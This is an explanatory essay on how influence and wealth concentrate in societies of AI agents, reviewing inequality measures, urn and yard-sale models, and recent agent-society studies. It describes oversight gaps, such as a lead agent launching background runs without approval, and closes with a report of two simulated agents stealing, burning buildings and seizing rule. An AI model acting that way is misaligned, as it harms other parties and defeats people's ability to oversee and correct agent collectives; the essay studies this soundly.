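# Should Societies of AI Agents Be Designed to Resist Concentration of Influence?

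## What is an agent society, and how is influence in it measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps toward a task. Today it is usually a language model (a program that learned to read and write from large amounts of text) with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, and a memory of what it has done. People increasingly run agents that write parts of the same program, buy from one another, or comment on one another's posts. An agent society is a set of many agents that interact repeatedly and can affect one another's resources, beliefs or tasks.

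Researchers disagree about what else a group of agents needs to count as a society. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) recounts that the older literature on multi-agent systems defined an agent society as an open system, with roles and norms, that different kinds of agents could enter and leave. Researchers who work with language models use the term for small groups in conversation, simulations of human behaviour and whole economies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter requirements: each agent must have an objective that it could pursue even against the system's own goal, shared rules must bind the agents, the agents must make their own decisions, and a large population must interact over time. No agent society exists yet by this definition. For example, a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together don't qualify, because they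 exist only to serve the common goal.

The strict test is too narrow for studying influence, though it suits the study of norms or markets. Influence is an agent's capacity to change what other agents do or what the group decides. One member of a coding team can determine what the team builds whether or not its teammates have objectives of their own. Influence is concentrated when a large share of it belongs to a small share of the agents.

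### Three arrangements

In a team with an appointed coordinator, the designers give one agent, which engineers often call an orchestrator, authority to assign work to the others and combine the results. *Multiagent orchestration* describes one such system, which the AI company Anthropic offers to developers. A lead agent gives tasks to subagents, each subagent works in its own thread with its own conversation history, and the lead reads their reports. Delegation goes only one level deep, and a session holds at most 25 subagent threads at a time. The lead can also write a program that runs many agents in phases in the background, and a developer can allow the lead to delegate to copies of itself.

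In an open market, no one assigns the work. Agents trade under common rules, each for its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). The size of this economy is hard to establish. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covered 386,665 registered agent identities, and 11.64 million payments made over 30 days on a single blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for each purchase in digital currency. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues showed in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) that the payment count is not a reliable measure of adoption. An intermediary covers the transaction fee, so an interested party can manufacture payments almost for free.

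A self-organising population starts with no coordinator or market. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) built small populations of this kind, each with 50 agents that have fixed personas and write their own memories. The agents meet only on three social-media platforms and choose when to read, post, reply or stop. Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, is a larger and much messier case. An agent that the others come to follow in such a population is an emergent leader, because no designer gave it authority.

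Real systems mix these arrangements. *Economy of Minds* (2026), for instance, uses economic incentives among agents to coordinate the kind of task that usually goes to a coordinated team.

### What can concentrate

Suppose four agents vote on how to spend a shared budget. A, B and C have one vote each, and D has five. D has the most authority, meaning the right to make decisions or assign tasks. Authority is one of four things that a few agents can accumulate, and D need not have the most of the other three.

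Resources are money, computing time, data and anything else an agent needs to act. One number is not enough to measure how unequally they are distributed. *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which agents post tasks, bid for them and pay each other, reports inequality in final wealth separately from inequality in completed contracts, because the agents that do the most work may not end up the wealthiest.

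Attention is what other agents read, follow and answer. B might have a single vote and still write the proposals that everyone discusses.

Network researchers measure an agent's position with betweenness, which counts how often the agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose B, C and D can message each other only through A. A lies on the path for all three pairs (B and C, B and D, C and D), so it has all the betweenness in the group but an eighth of the votes. A cannot outvote D, but it can delay, shorten or distort the messages D receives before voting.

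Counting links can miss much of the concentration that betweenness shows. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) mapped 30 days of activity on Moltbook and linked agents that had joined the same bursts of comments or votes. The top 1% of agents held 12.34% of the links and 45.76% of the betweenness.

### Activity is not influence

Posts, messages and completed steps are the easiest activity to count in an agent society, but they are a poor measure of influence. The busiest account that Mukherjee and colleagues recorded wrote more than 2,600 posts and comments, yet it is not among the ten accounts whose posts drew the most discussion. The top account on that list drew 3,191 comments with three posts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between how much an agent posted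 and its follower count. Karma, the platform's reputation score, correlated somewhat more strongly with follower count, at 0.43. The sample was only 3,050 posts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Attention doesn't guarantee influence either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared what Moltbook agents wrote before and after they commented on a post. On average, commenting had no measurable effect on the direction of their later writing, and agents were as likely to drift away from the post as toward it. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found that some agents' comments almost always prompted further comments in the same thread. These findings are compatible, because an agent can reliably provoke replies without changing what the repliers do later. Only a change in later behavior would be much of a concern to anyone overseeing the group.

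*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports "elites" among agents and measures concentration by the share of claims (intermediate steps of reasoning) that the most productive agents contribute. This share measures output. The top contributors may also steer the group, but showing that requires separate evidence.

### Four measures and one example

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when all holdings are equal, to nearly 1, when one holder in a large group has everything. It is the average gap between two agents' holdings, divided by twice the mean holding. The average covers every ordered pair of agents, including each agent paired with itself. The four voters form 16 such pairs. The six that pair D with another voter have a gap of 4, and the other ten have a gap of 0. The average gap is 24/16 = 1.5 and the mean holding is 2, so the Gini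 is 1.5/4 = 0.375. With four agents, it cannot exceed 0.75.

A simpler measure is the top share, the fraction of the total that the largest holders have between them. D makes up the top quarter of the group and has 5/8 of the votes, so the top quarter's share is 62.5%.

The effective number of agents is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here the shares are 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8, their squares add up to 28/64, and the effective number is 64/28, or 2.29. The votes are about as concentrated as if 2.3 agents had equal shares. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) applies it to the market shares of competing agents.

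These measures all describe what agents hold, but they don't account for the rule that turns holdings into decisions. Under majority rule, D wins every vote whatever A, B and C do, so the group has no balance, even though an effective number of 2.29 suggests some.

The Banzhaf power index does use the rule. It considers every coalition with enough votes to win, and counts an agent as critical to a coalition if the coalition would lose without it. An agent's Banzhaf share is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all agents. With eight votes, a majority is five. The winning coalitions are the eight that include D. D is critical to all of them and no other agent is critical to any, so D's Banzhaf share is 100%.

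If the votes stay the same but the threshold rises to three quarters, or six votes, D needs at least one partner, which leaves seven winning coalitions. D is critical to all seven, while A, B and C are each critical only once, when that agent is D's only partner. D's share drops to 70%. If decisions must be unanimous, every agent has a veto and each has a share of 25%.

| Group and rule | Gini | Largest agent's vote share | Effective number | Largest agent's Banzhaf share |
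|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5; majority | 0.375 | 62.5% | 2.29 | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5; three quarters | 0.375 | 62.5% | 2.29 | 70% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5; unanimity | 0.375 | 62.5% | 2.29 | 25% |
| Same four plus four agents without votes; majority | 0.688 | 62.5% | 2.29 | 100% |
| Eight agents with one vote each; majority | 0 | 12.5% | 8 | 12.5% |

The fourth row shows that idle accounts can inflate the Gini coefficient. When four of them join, it rises from 0.375 to 0.688, although nobody's power changes. Percentile shares have the same weakness, since the top quarter of this larger group is two agents, with 75% of the votes. Open platforms have many idle accounts, so a figure for inequality means little unless the reader knows which agents were counted. Venkatesh and Cui address this by computing shares both for all agents and for the active ones alone.

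The Banzhaf index has a narrower range of use because it needs an explicit decision rule, so it can be applied to a committee of agents but not to a social network. It also assumes that every coalition is equally likely, which is often false for agents.

### Copies and principals

Influence can be concentrated even when every agent has an equal vote, as in the last row of the table. Suppose five of those eight agents are copies of D, all run by D's principal, while A, B and C each serve a different principal. D's principal then has five of the eight votes and decides everything, just as before. Counting by agent gives a Gini of 0 and an effective number of 8. Counting by principal again gives 0.375 and 2.29, with a Banzhaf share of 100% for D's principal.

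Agents that are copies of one model don't necessarily have the same principal, since copies can serve rivals and agents on different models can serve one owner. Copies are a problem even when their principals differ, because they tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents on the same model started work on a shared program at the same time. Of 30 agents, 18 gave their separate line of work the same name. If agents are this similar, many are likely to make the same bad decision, even if none of them influenced the others.

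Counting agents is often easier than finding out who controls them. Among the 11,874 Moltbook agents in their data, Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 linked to one account on the social network X, which belonged to Moltbook's founder, who had created many agents for maintenance and testing. No other X account was linked to more than four. The founder's account was also linked to all ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion. A linked account is weak evidence of who controls an agent day to day, but it is reason to doubt any count that treats the ten as independent.

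### Oversight and the design question

A collective of agents is overseeable if people can see what it is doing, tell who caused it, and stop or correct it in time. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met.

People can review the results of their agents' deals without noticing that they lost out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, and no person approved the deals during trading. The company also ran trial markets in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. When the participants reviewed the results, they rated both models' deals as equally fair, and those who lost out did not notice, though this was a friendly pilot among colleagues.

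Attribution fails when records don't show who is in control. In the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied, for example, nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. Agents can also act too fast for the people in charge to correct them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes partly sealed "sandbox" markets for agents, points out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to intervene in real time. It adds that when a system's agents answer to many different users and organisations, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system.

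A team of agents under a coordinator is easier to oversee. In Anthropic's system, a developer can list, read and interrupt the agents' threads. However, the lead agent can start a background run of many agents without approval. The developer can tell it to wait for approval, but nothing enforces that instruction.

Appointing a coordinator deliberately concentrates influence, so the question for designers is how far to limit concentration, rather than whether to allow any. They could add rules that keep a small share of agents, counted by principal as well as by account, from gaining or keeping a large share of a society's resources, attention, connecting positions or authority. Such rules are worth having if they make the collective easier to oversee or improve its results, and if these benefits outweigh any loss of performance and the burden of enforcement.

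## Why does influence concentrate among agents that start out equal?

Agents that run on the same model, with the same instructions and the same budget, can still end up with very unequal influence. Chance soon creates differences between them, and some rules of interaction preserve or enlarge those differences. Mathematicians have studied two such rules closely. In one, agents favour whatever other agents have already chosen. In the other, agents trade on fair terms but stake a fraction of their wealth in each trade.

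### Reinforced choice

Suppose an agent needs help and can ask either of two others, one that has helped three times before and one that has helped once. In the simplest model, the probability that the agent asks a helper with past activity x is proportional to x^β, where the exponent β sets how much past activity counts. If β is 0, each helper has a 50% chance of being asked. If β is 1, the busier helper has a 75% chance, and if β is 2, it has a 90% chance. For any β above 0, activity attracts more activity, which network researchers call preferential attachment. The same model can describe choices among songs, proposals or intermediate results.

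Each choice adds 1 to the activity of the chosen option, and the next agent chooses based on the new totals. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes how the long-run outcome changes at β = 1 when the set of options is fixed.

When β is below 1, all options end up with equal shares, whatever they started with. For example, if two options have activities of 3 and 1 and β is 0.5, the leader gets the next choice 63% of the time. That is less than its current 75% share, so its share tends to fall.

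At exactly 1, the leader gets the next choice 75% of the time, so its share stays the same on average. Early choices shift the shares by chance, but each later choice matters less as the totals grow, so the shares settle at random values. If four options start with an activity of 1 each, every possible final division of the total is equally likely, and the leader ends with 52% on average.

When β is above 1, the leader's advantage grows, and from some point on a single option gets every choice. Chance determines which option that is, usually early. If two options each start with an activity of 1 and β is 2, the first one chosen has a 54% chance of getting every later choice too. Oliveira (2018) proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that an option with more than half of a large total will most likely keep its lead.

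If β is just below 1, shares can take a very long time to even out. At 0.9, the number of choices must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the gap between an option's share and an equal share, so the group would look permanently unequal in any practical experiment. If β is below 0.5, the number of choices only has to grow about fourfold, and the leading option never stops changing.

Reinforcement also affects how far success reflects quality. With a β of 0.5, an option that is intrinsically twice as attractive as another ends up with four times the share, so reinforcement exaggerates the difference but the better option still leads. With a β above 1, the worse option can take everything if it gets lucky early, so an agent that dominates a group with reinforcement this strong may be no better than the others.

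### When new options keep arriving

Open societies rarely have a fixed set of options, because new agents join and new proposals appear. *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model* (Collevecchio, Cotar and LiCalzi, 2012) studies a process in which each newcomer either founds a new group or joins an existing one. If β is at most 1, every group keeps growing without limit. If β is above 1, only one group does, and all the others eventually stop. When later groups attract members much more strongly than earlier ones, it can also happen that each leader loses its place to a stronger, newer group.

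At β = 1, the leader can keep a large share forever if the set of options is fixed, but if newcomers keep arriving, its share shrinks even as its total grows. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz calculated this in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* for a network in which each newcomer links to one existing member. At β = 1, the number of links follows a power law, a distribution in which most members have very few links and a few have a great many. The most popular member's links grow roughly with the square root of the population. In a population of a million, that is on the order of 1,000 links, or a tenth of a percent of the total. When β is above 1, a single member receives nearly all the links. Older members also have more links on average, so arriving early is an advantage even if everyone is equally attractive.

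### Fair bets that make one agent rich

Wealth can concentrate even if no agent favours popular partners. In the yard-sale model, which the science writer Brian Hayes named in 2002, two agents meet at random and bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. The bet represents the small errors in any trade, where one side pays slightly too much or too little.

Suppose the stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, and that agent has $100. If it wins one bet and loses the next, it goes up to $120 and then down to $96. If it loses first, it goes down to $80 and then up to $96. Either way, one win and one loss leave it 4% poorer. The bets are still fair, because the four equally likely outcomes of two bets are $144, $96, $96 and $64, which average $100. But three of the four are below $100, and the $144 outcome offsets them in the average. An agent that is the poorer partner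 in 100 such bets and wins half of them keeps only 13% of its wealth.

A partner with $1,000 would stake the same $20 in the first bet, which is only 2% of its wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) attributes the concentration to the wealthy risking a smaller fraction of their money in each bet, which lets them lose more often without endangering their position.

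In the long run, one agent owns everything. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that uses the sum of squared shares, the same quantity that determines the effective number of agents. If four agents have 25% each, the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. A first bet at 20% moves five percentage points from one agent to another, which raises the sum to 0.255 and lowers the effective number to 3.92. Later bets can lower the sum, but on average each fair bet raises it by twice the square of the amount at stake. The sum can never exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Since every stake is a fraction of the poorer partner's wealth, the stakes can only shrink towards zero if all agents but one run out of money.

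An agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, so agents that start out equal have equal chances. Always staking a smaller fraction out of caution does not change an agent's chance.

Wealth can still concentrate even when bets slightly favour the poorer partner. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) derives the winning probability that the poorer partner needs to avoid losing out in the long run, which is about 55% for a 20% stake. At 52%, the poorer partner gains on average from each bet, but wealth still ends up with one agent.

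The result depends on how the agents set the stake. If the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth, rich agents have far more to lose, and the distribution stabilizes short of total concentration. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that no profit-seeking agent would trade with a poorer one under this rule. In the yard-sale model, rich and poor agents have no such reason to avoid each other.

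The model shows that fair rules and equal starting budgets do not guarantee lasting equality, but it leaves out so much that it is a poor guide to how fast a real market of agents would become unequal. Its agents produce nothing, no trade benefits both sides, and no principal tops up an agent's budget. Adding even a very small wealth tax would keep a single agent from owning everything.

### What happened in teams of 8 to 512 agents

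Venkatesh and Cui looked for reinforcement in teams of language-model agents that solved tasks together. All agents in a team used the same model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) and the same basic prompt. The researchers connected them in seven ways: a chain, a star, a tree, a hierarchy, a fully connected group, a sparse mesh, and a network that routed messages by reputation. The tasks covered question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. In about 98,000 runs of 20 steps each, the researchers recorded more than 1.5 million events in which agents delegated work or revised, contradicted or merged each other's claims.

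Larger teams were more unequal:

| Agents | Gini of effort | Share of the top 10% | Effective number, as a fraction of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% | 0.73 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% | 0.64 |

Venkatesh and Cui attribute this concentration to reinforcement. Claims that had already attracted activity were more likely to attract more, and agents whose claims attracted activity early kept returning to them. Venkatesh and Cui also report a correlation of 0.97 between the strength of reinforcement and the share of the top 10%.

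However, the reinforcement they measured is weak. They estimate β at 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.07 and 0.15 for the three other models. At 0.16, a claim with 100 times the activity of another is only about twice as likely to be chosen next. With a fixed set of options, a β this low would eventually make all shares equal. With a million options and new ones constantly arriving, the most popular would have roughly 20 links under the formula of Krapivsky and colleagues, compared with 1,000 at β = 1. The runs were short, so these long-run results don't apply to them directly, but the measured values give no reason to expect a few claims, or their authors, to take over permanently.

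The other main evidence for reinforcement is that the sizes of cascades follow a power law with an upper cutoff. A cascade is everything that grows out of one original claim. But such power laws can arise even when agents have no preference for active claims. A cascade of 50 claims offers 50 places to respond, so agents that pick claims at random will extend it ten times as often as a cascade of five. Whole cascades therefore grow like a Pólya urn with a β of 1. *Modeling trend progression through an extension of the Polya Urn Process* (2015) gives the exponent of the resulting power law as 1 + 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a new item starts its own group. If 18% of claims started new cascades, the exponent would be 2.22, the value Venkatesh and Cui measured for total activity.

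Chance may also explain much of the inequality among agents. Venkatesh and Cui compare the top agents' share with an equal split, but chance alone would make the split unequal. If claims were assigned to 512 agents at random, with an average of two per agent, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.39 and the top 10% would make about 24% of the claims. With an average of eight per agent, the Gini would be 0.20. A fair test would compare each team's split with a random allocation of the same number of claims.

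Chance cannot easily explain why effort is more concentrated in some arrangements of agents than in others. With GPT-4o-mini, the top 10% of agents contributed 17% of the effort in chains, 21% in hierarchies, and 32% in both stars and fully connected groups. The agents in a star start out equal only in ability, since the one in the middle has a better position. The fully connected group is more interesting because no agent in it has a better position than any other.

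### Too little merging

Delegation and contradiction create new branches of work, while merging brings branches back together. Venkatesh and Cui found that large cascades had plenty of delegation and contradiction but little merging. Merges made up 19% of the events in a median-sized cascade but only 8% in the largest 1%. Over the same range, delegation rose from 30% to 45% and contradiction from 21% to 34%. Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradiction and less merging than the successful ones. Venkatesh and Cui argue that unresolved work piles up on the few agents already involved in it, which increases their dominance.

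To test this, they built an intervention called Deficit-Triggered Integration. For each cascade, the system uses the number of events to estimate how much merging is needed, then subtracts the merges that have already happened. When the shortfall exceeds a threshold set in advance from ordinary runs, the system holds back further branching. It collects the latest claim from every active branch, has a model combine them into one, sends the result to the agents working on that cascade, and restarts the count.

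The intervention raised task success in every reported combination of task and arrangement. The relative gains ranged from 2.07% for question answering in chains to 12.34% for planning in densely connected groups. Planning tasks with GPT-4o-mini had an average success rate of 45%, and a 12.34% gain from that rate would be five or six percentage points. Large cascades still formed, but the top agents' share of effort fell.

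This is decent evidence that more merging at the right moment helps, but the intervention also changed concentration, so the result does not show that lower concentration itself helps. Merging may even increase another kind of concentration. The merged claim becomes the shared starting point for every agent in the cascade, so whichever model writes it can shape what they all do next, even though writing it adds only one event to a count of effort.

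### How far to trust these numbers

Some figures in the study's appendix cannot be right. It gives the most active agent in a team of eight a share of 0.04, but the largest of eight shares can't be lower than 0.125. For 512 agents it gives 0.11. If one agent had 11% of the effort, the sum of squared shares would be at least 0.012 and the effective number could not exceed 83, but the table implies about 328. Venkatesh and Cui may have used a different formula for the effective number, but that would not explain the figure for eight agents. The event counts also differ, with 411,300 whole cascades in the main text and about 170,000 in the appendix. These discrepancies don't prove that the Gini coefficients are wrong, but I would not rely on their exact values.

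The workload also differed between small and large teams. The benchmarks did not contain enough related tasks for hundreds of agents, so the researchers used a language model to generate more and linked them at random. Their formula gives five tasks for eight agents and 105 for 512. Some of the increase in inequality may therefore come from the larger and more artificial workload.

All four models date from 2024, and the agents could read only 4,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 words. Agents that can read much more of the shared record might spread their attention more widely, or agree more quickly on which claims deserve it. In the study, effort was more concentrated among agents running on more capable models. The most active 10% of agents contributed 14% of the effort with the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 25% with GPT-4o-mini, which solved the most tasks. Four models are too few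 to establish a trend, and an agent's share of the effort does not measure its authority.

### An experiment on herding

It is hard to separate reinforcement from chance or quality using recorded activity. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the same population several times, with and without information about earlier choices. Their design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs.

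The researchers generated 48 new songs, which the agents could read but not hear. Each agent saw the titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In the independent condition, agents knew nothing about earlier recommendations. Under weak influence, they saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. Under strong influence, they also saw these counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first. The researchers ran each of 13 models in one independent world of 1,440 agents and in eight separate worlds of 720 agents for each level of influence. All the agents in a world used the same model but had different personas and musical tastes.

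Recommendations became much more concentrated when agents could see the counts. The table gives the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations, with the increase over the independent condition in brackets. For Music Lab's human participants, who downloaded songs instead of recommending them, it gives only the increases.

| Population | Independent | Weak influence | Strong influence |
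|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 (+0.129) | 0.722 (+0.194) |
| Eight non-reasoning models | 0.395 | 0.737 (+0.342) | 0.838 (+0.443) |
| Humans | 0.187 | +0.153 | +0.311 |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Seeing counts of each other's choices increased inequality less among these models than among humans, but more among other models than among humans. Without any influence, choices were already more unequal among both groups of models than among humans. Herding cannot explain that inequality, because the agents did not know each other's choices. Many of them liked the same songs despite their different personas.

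The Gini coefficient alone therefore can't show how much herding took place. A better sign is that different songs won in different parallel worlds. Among non-reasoning models, the songs' shares differed between worlds more than twice as much as among humans. Reasoning models were only slightly less predictable than humans on average, and three of the five were slightly more predictable under strong influence.

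Early choices had lasting effects. Hashemi and colleagues compared the recommendations of the first 30 agents in each strong-influence world with those of all later agents. For non-reasoning models, the two sets of recommendations had an average correlation of 0.93, while a song's success had a correlation of only 0.34 with its appeal in the independent world. For reasoning models, the two figures were 0.88 and 0.69. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, with 0.998 and 0.118, which means its later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 had happened to set.

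Humans tended to correct such accidents. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices followed the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. With language models, choices moved closer to independent appeal in some worlds and further from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This looks like a β of 1 or more, but the researchers did not estimate β, and 720 agents are too few to distinguish a permanent effect from the very slow recovery that occurs when β is just below 1.

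The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to music, chose how many songs to try and saw a different layout, so some of the gap may come from the task. The comparison among models is more reliable because they all did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general capability index departed less from their independent choices, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. Venkatesh and Cui's four models showed the opposite pattern. Both findings can be true, since a capable agent may be better at both ignoring a popularity count and picking out claims worth building on. Hashemi and colleagues caution that harder tasks, direct conversation and rewards for conformity could make even capable models more susceptible.

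Popularity in this experiment concentrated among songs, not agents. Each agent acted once, anonymously, and gained nothing if a song it recommended did well. The first 30 agents influenced the result much more than the last 30, purely because of their place in the queue, but they had no further turn in which to use that influence. Reinforcement gives agents lasting influence only when the options are themselves agents, for example when agents choose whom to follow, hire or consult. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern of concentration when language-model agents chose their own connections.

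## Does wealth concentrate in simulated agent economies and markets?

Simulated economies produced inequality long before language models existed. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, agents live on a grid where sugar grows in two heaps. At each step an agent moves to the free cell with the most sugar it can see, collects the sugar, and burns some of it to stay alive. In the basic version nobody trades, invests or steals, yet a few agents end up with a lot of sugar while most have little. Some agents see further or burn less sugar than others, so the inequality comes from unequal abilities and lucky locations as well as from the rules.

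Later models let agents learn. *An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) gave each agent a neural network that decides how much to save and learns from that agent's own past. Agents often learned badly, saving either nothing or far too much. These mistakes made wealth more unequal, and the descendants of over-savers often kept over-saving, so large fortunes lasted. Inequality also arose in Liang's (2025) simulated Neolithic village, where affluent households formed tightly knit networks.

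Like the yard-sale model, these simulations show that inequality can arise among agents that are neither greedy nor very intelligent. They are a weak guide to language-model agents, which have habits from training that no economist specified.

### A town where money stopped moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) places 100 language-model agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. Each agent has a wallet, a bank balance, a memory and 19 possible actions, such as buying food, working a shift or paying another agent. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and pay its wages. Money enters or leaves the town only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government, and the researchers checked every agent's balance against its transactions in all 91 runs.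 Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B for every agent.

To see where new money goes, the researchers varied the number of tourists twelvefold:

| Two-week totals | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
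| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 0.90 | 0.20 | |

More businesses made sales, and each of them sold more, but almost none of the extra money reached workers. The 3% difference in wages is well within what chance would produce. Prices hardly moved. Only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 tool calls per run set a price, and at most 0.32% of the 3,981 menu items ever changed price.

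The Gini coefficient of the agents' wealth was 0.671 whether the town had few tourists or many. However, the coefficient covers only the agents' own balances, and the extra money probably went to businesses, which hold their takings in separate accounts. Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains concentrate among business owners. If so, a Gini coefficient that counted each business as part of its owner's wealth would have risen, but they do not report one. They do report that businesses held 5.1 million rupees more when there were many tourists, but do not explain why this increase was so much larger than the extra revenue of about 1 million.

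Agents also kept most of the money they were given directly. One day into nine of the runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random. When the runs ended thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of it. On average, they had spent only 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though such estimates usually cover three months or more. The agents also had little to spend money on, which may explain part of their thrift.

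This kind of hoarding preserves inequality without increasing it. A lucky agent keeps its windfall, but it does not use it to earn more, nor does it spend it in a way that would benefit others.

### Why the length of the run changes the answer

After two weeks, the order of the agents from richest to poorest had barely changed. The researchers therefore extended four runs with the middle rate of tourism to 12 weeks, and one to 26:

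| Length | Runs | Correlation of starting and final wealth ranks | Agents that changed wealth quintile | Final Gini | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80% of agents would move to a different quintile (fifth of the population). Starting ranks account for 93% of the variation in final ranks after two weeks and 57% after 26 weeks, as measured by the squared rank correlation.

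The main reason is that income is small compared with the wealth agents already have. Wages came to about 2,600 rupees per agent in two weeks, while the median agent had about 24,000, so two weeks of work could not move many agents past their richer neighbours. At the same rate, 26 weeks of wages would come to about 34,000 rupees per agent, which is enough to change the wealth ranking considerably. Stopping after two weeks would therefore make a slowly changing distribution look fixed.

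Nearly all the inequality was there at the start. The Gini coefficient was already about 0.67 in the first two weeks, when hardly any agent had changed rank, so trading cannot have created that inequality. In the 26-week run, the coefficient rose slightly to 0.674, fell to about 0.641 by week 10, and then settled near 0.643.

This fall in the Gini does not require much redistribution. If every agent gained the same number of rupees, a 5% rise in average wealth would lower the Gini from 0.674 to 0.643, because the gaps between agents would stay the same while the average rose. The agents' gains were not equal, since their ranks changed, but wages that do not depend on wealth tend to lower the Gini. In the yard-sale model, by contrast, the amounts at stake grow with wealth and no one earns a wage.

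The evidence that ranks become less fixed over time is fairly good, because all four 12-week runs had lower correlations than every two-week run. The 26-week figures come from a single run and could easily differ in another. The town also provides little evidence about influence that agents gain by persuasion, since about 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have at once.

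### Five towns where everyone started with the same money

Equal starting balances make it easier to see whether agents create inequality themselves. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, and every agent started with three credits. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

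An agent must spend credits to recharge its energy and dies if its energy runs out. New credits come from a regular contest in which the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant, so popular agents earn more. Agents can also give credits away or steal up to ten at a time.

All the agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died. Among the survivors elsewhere, the final Gini was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. Everyone started with three credits, so all this inequality arose during the run.

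The mixed town's Gini of 0.59 is more extreme than it looks because only three agents survived. The usual formula gives three agents a maximum Gini of 0.67, and at 0.59 the richest held around 90% of the survivors' credits. If the seven dead agents are counted as having nothing, the Gini rises to 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten agents. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (2026) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model where agents drop out of the competition. Inequality among all agents keeps growing, but under some conditions the Gini among those still active stays constant, so counting only survivors can hide much of the concentration.

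The mixed town is best known for two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira. Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of the town's 237 recorded acts of violence, theft and arson to them. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026) that the two declared themselves romantic partners, shared memories, burned down public buildings and became the town's rulers. According to Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, governance and relationships then broke down, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

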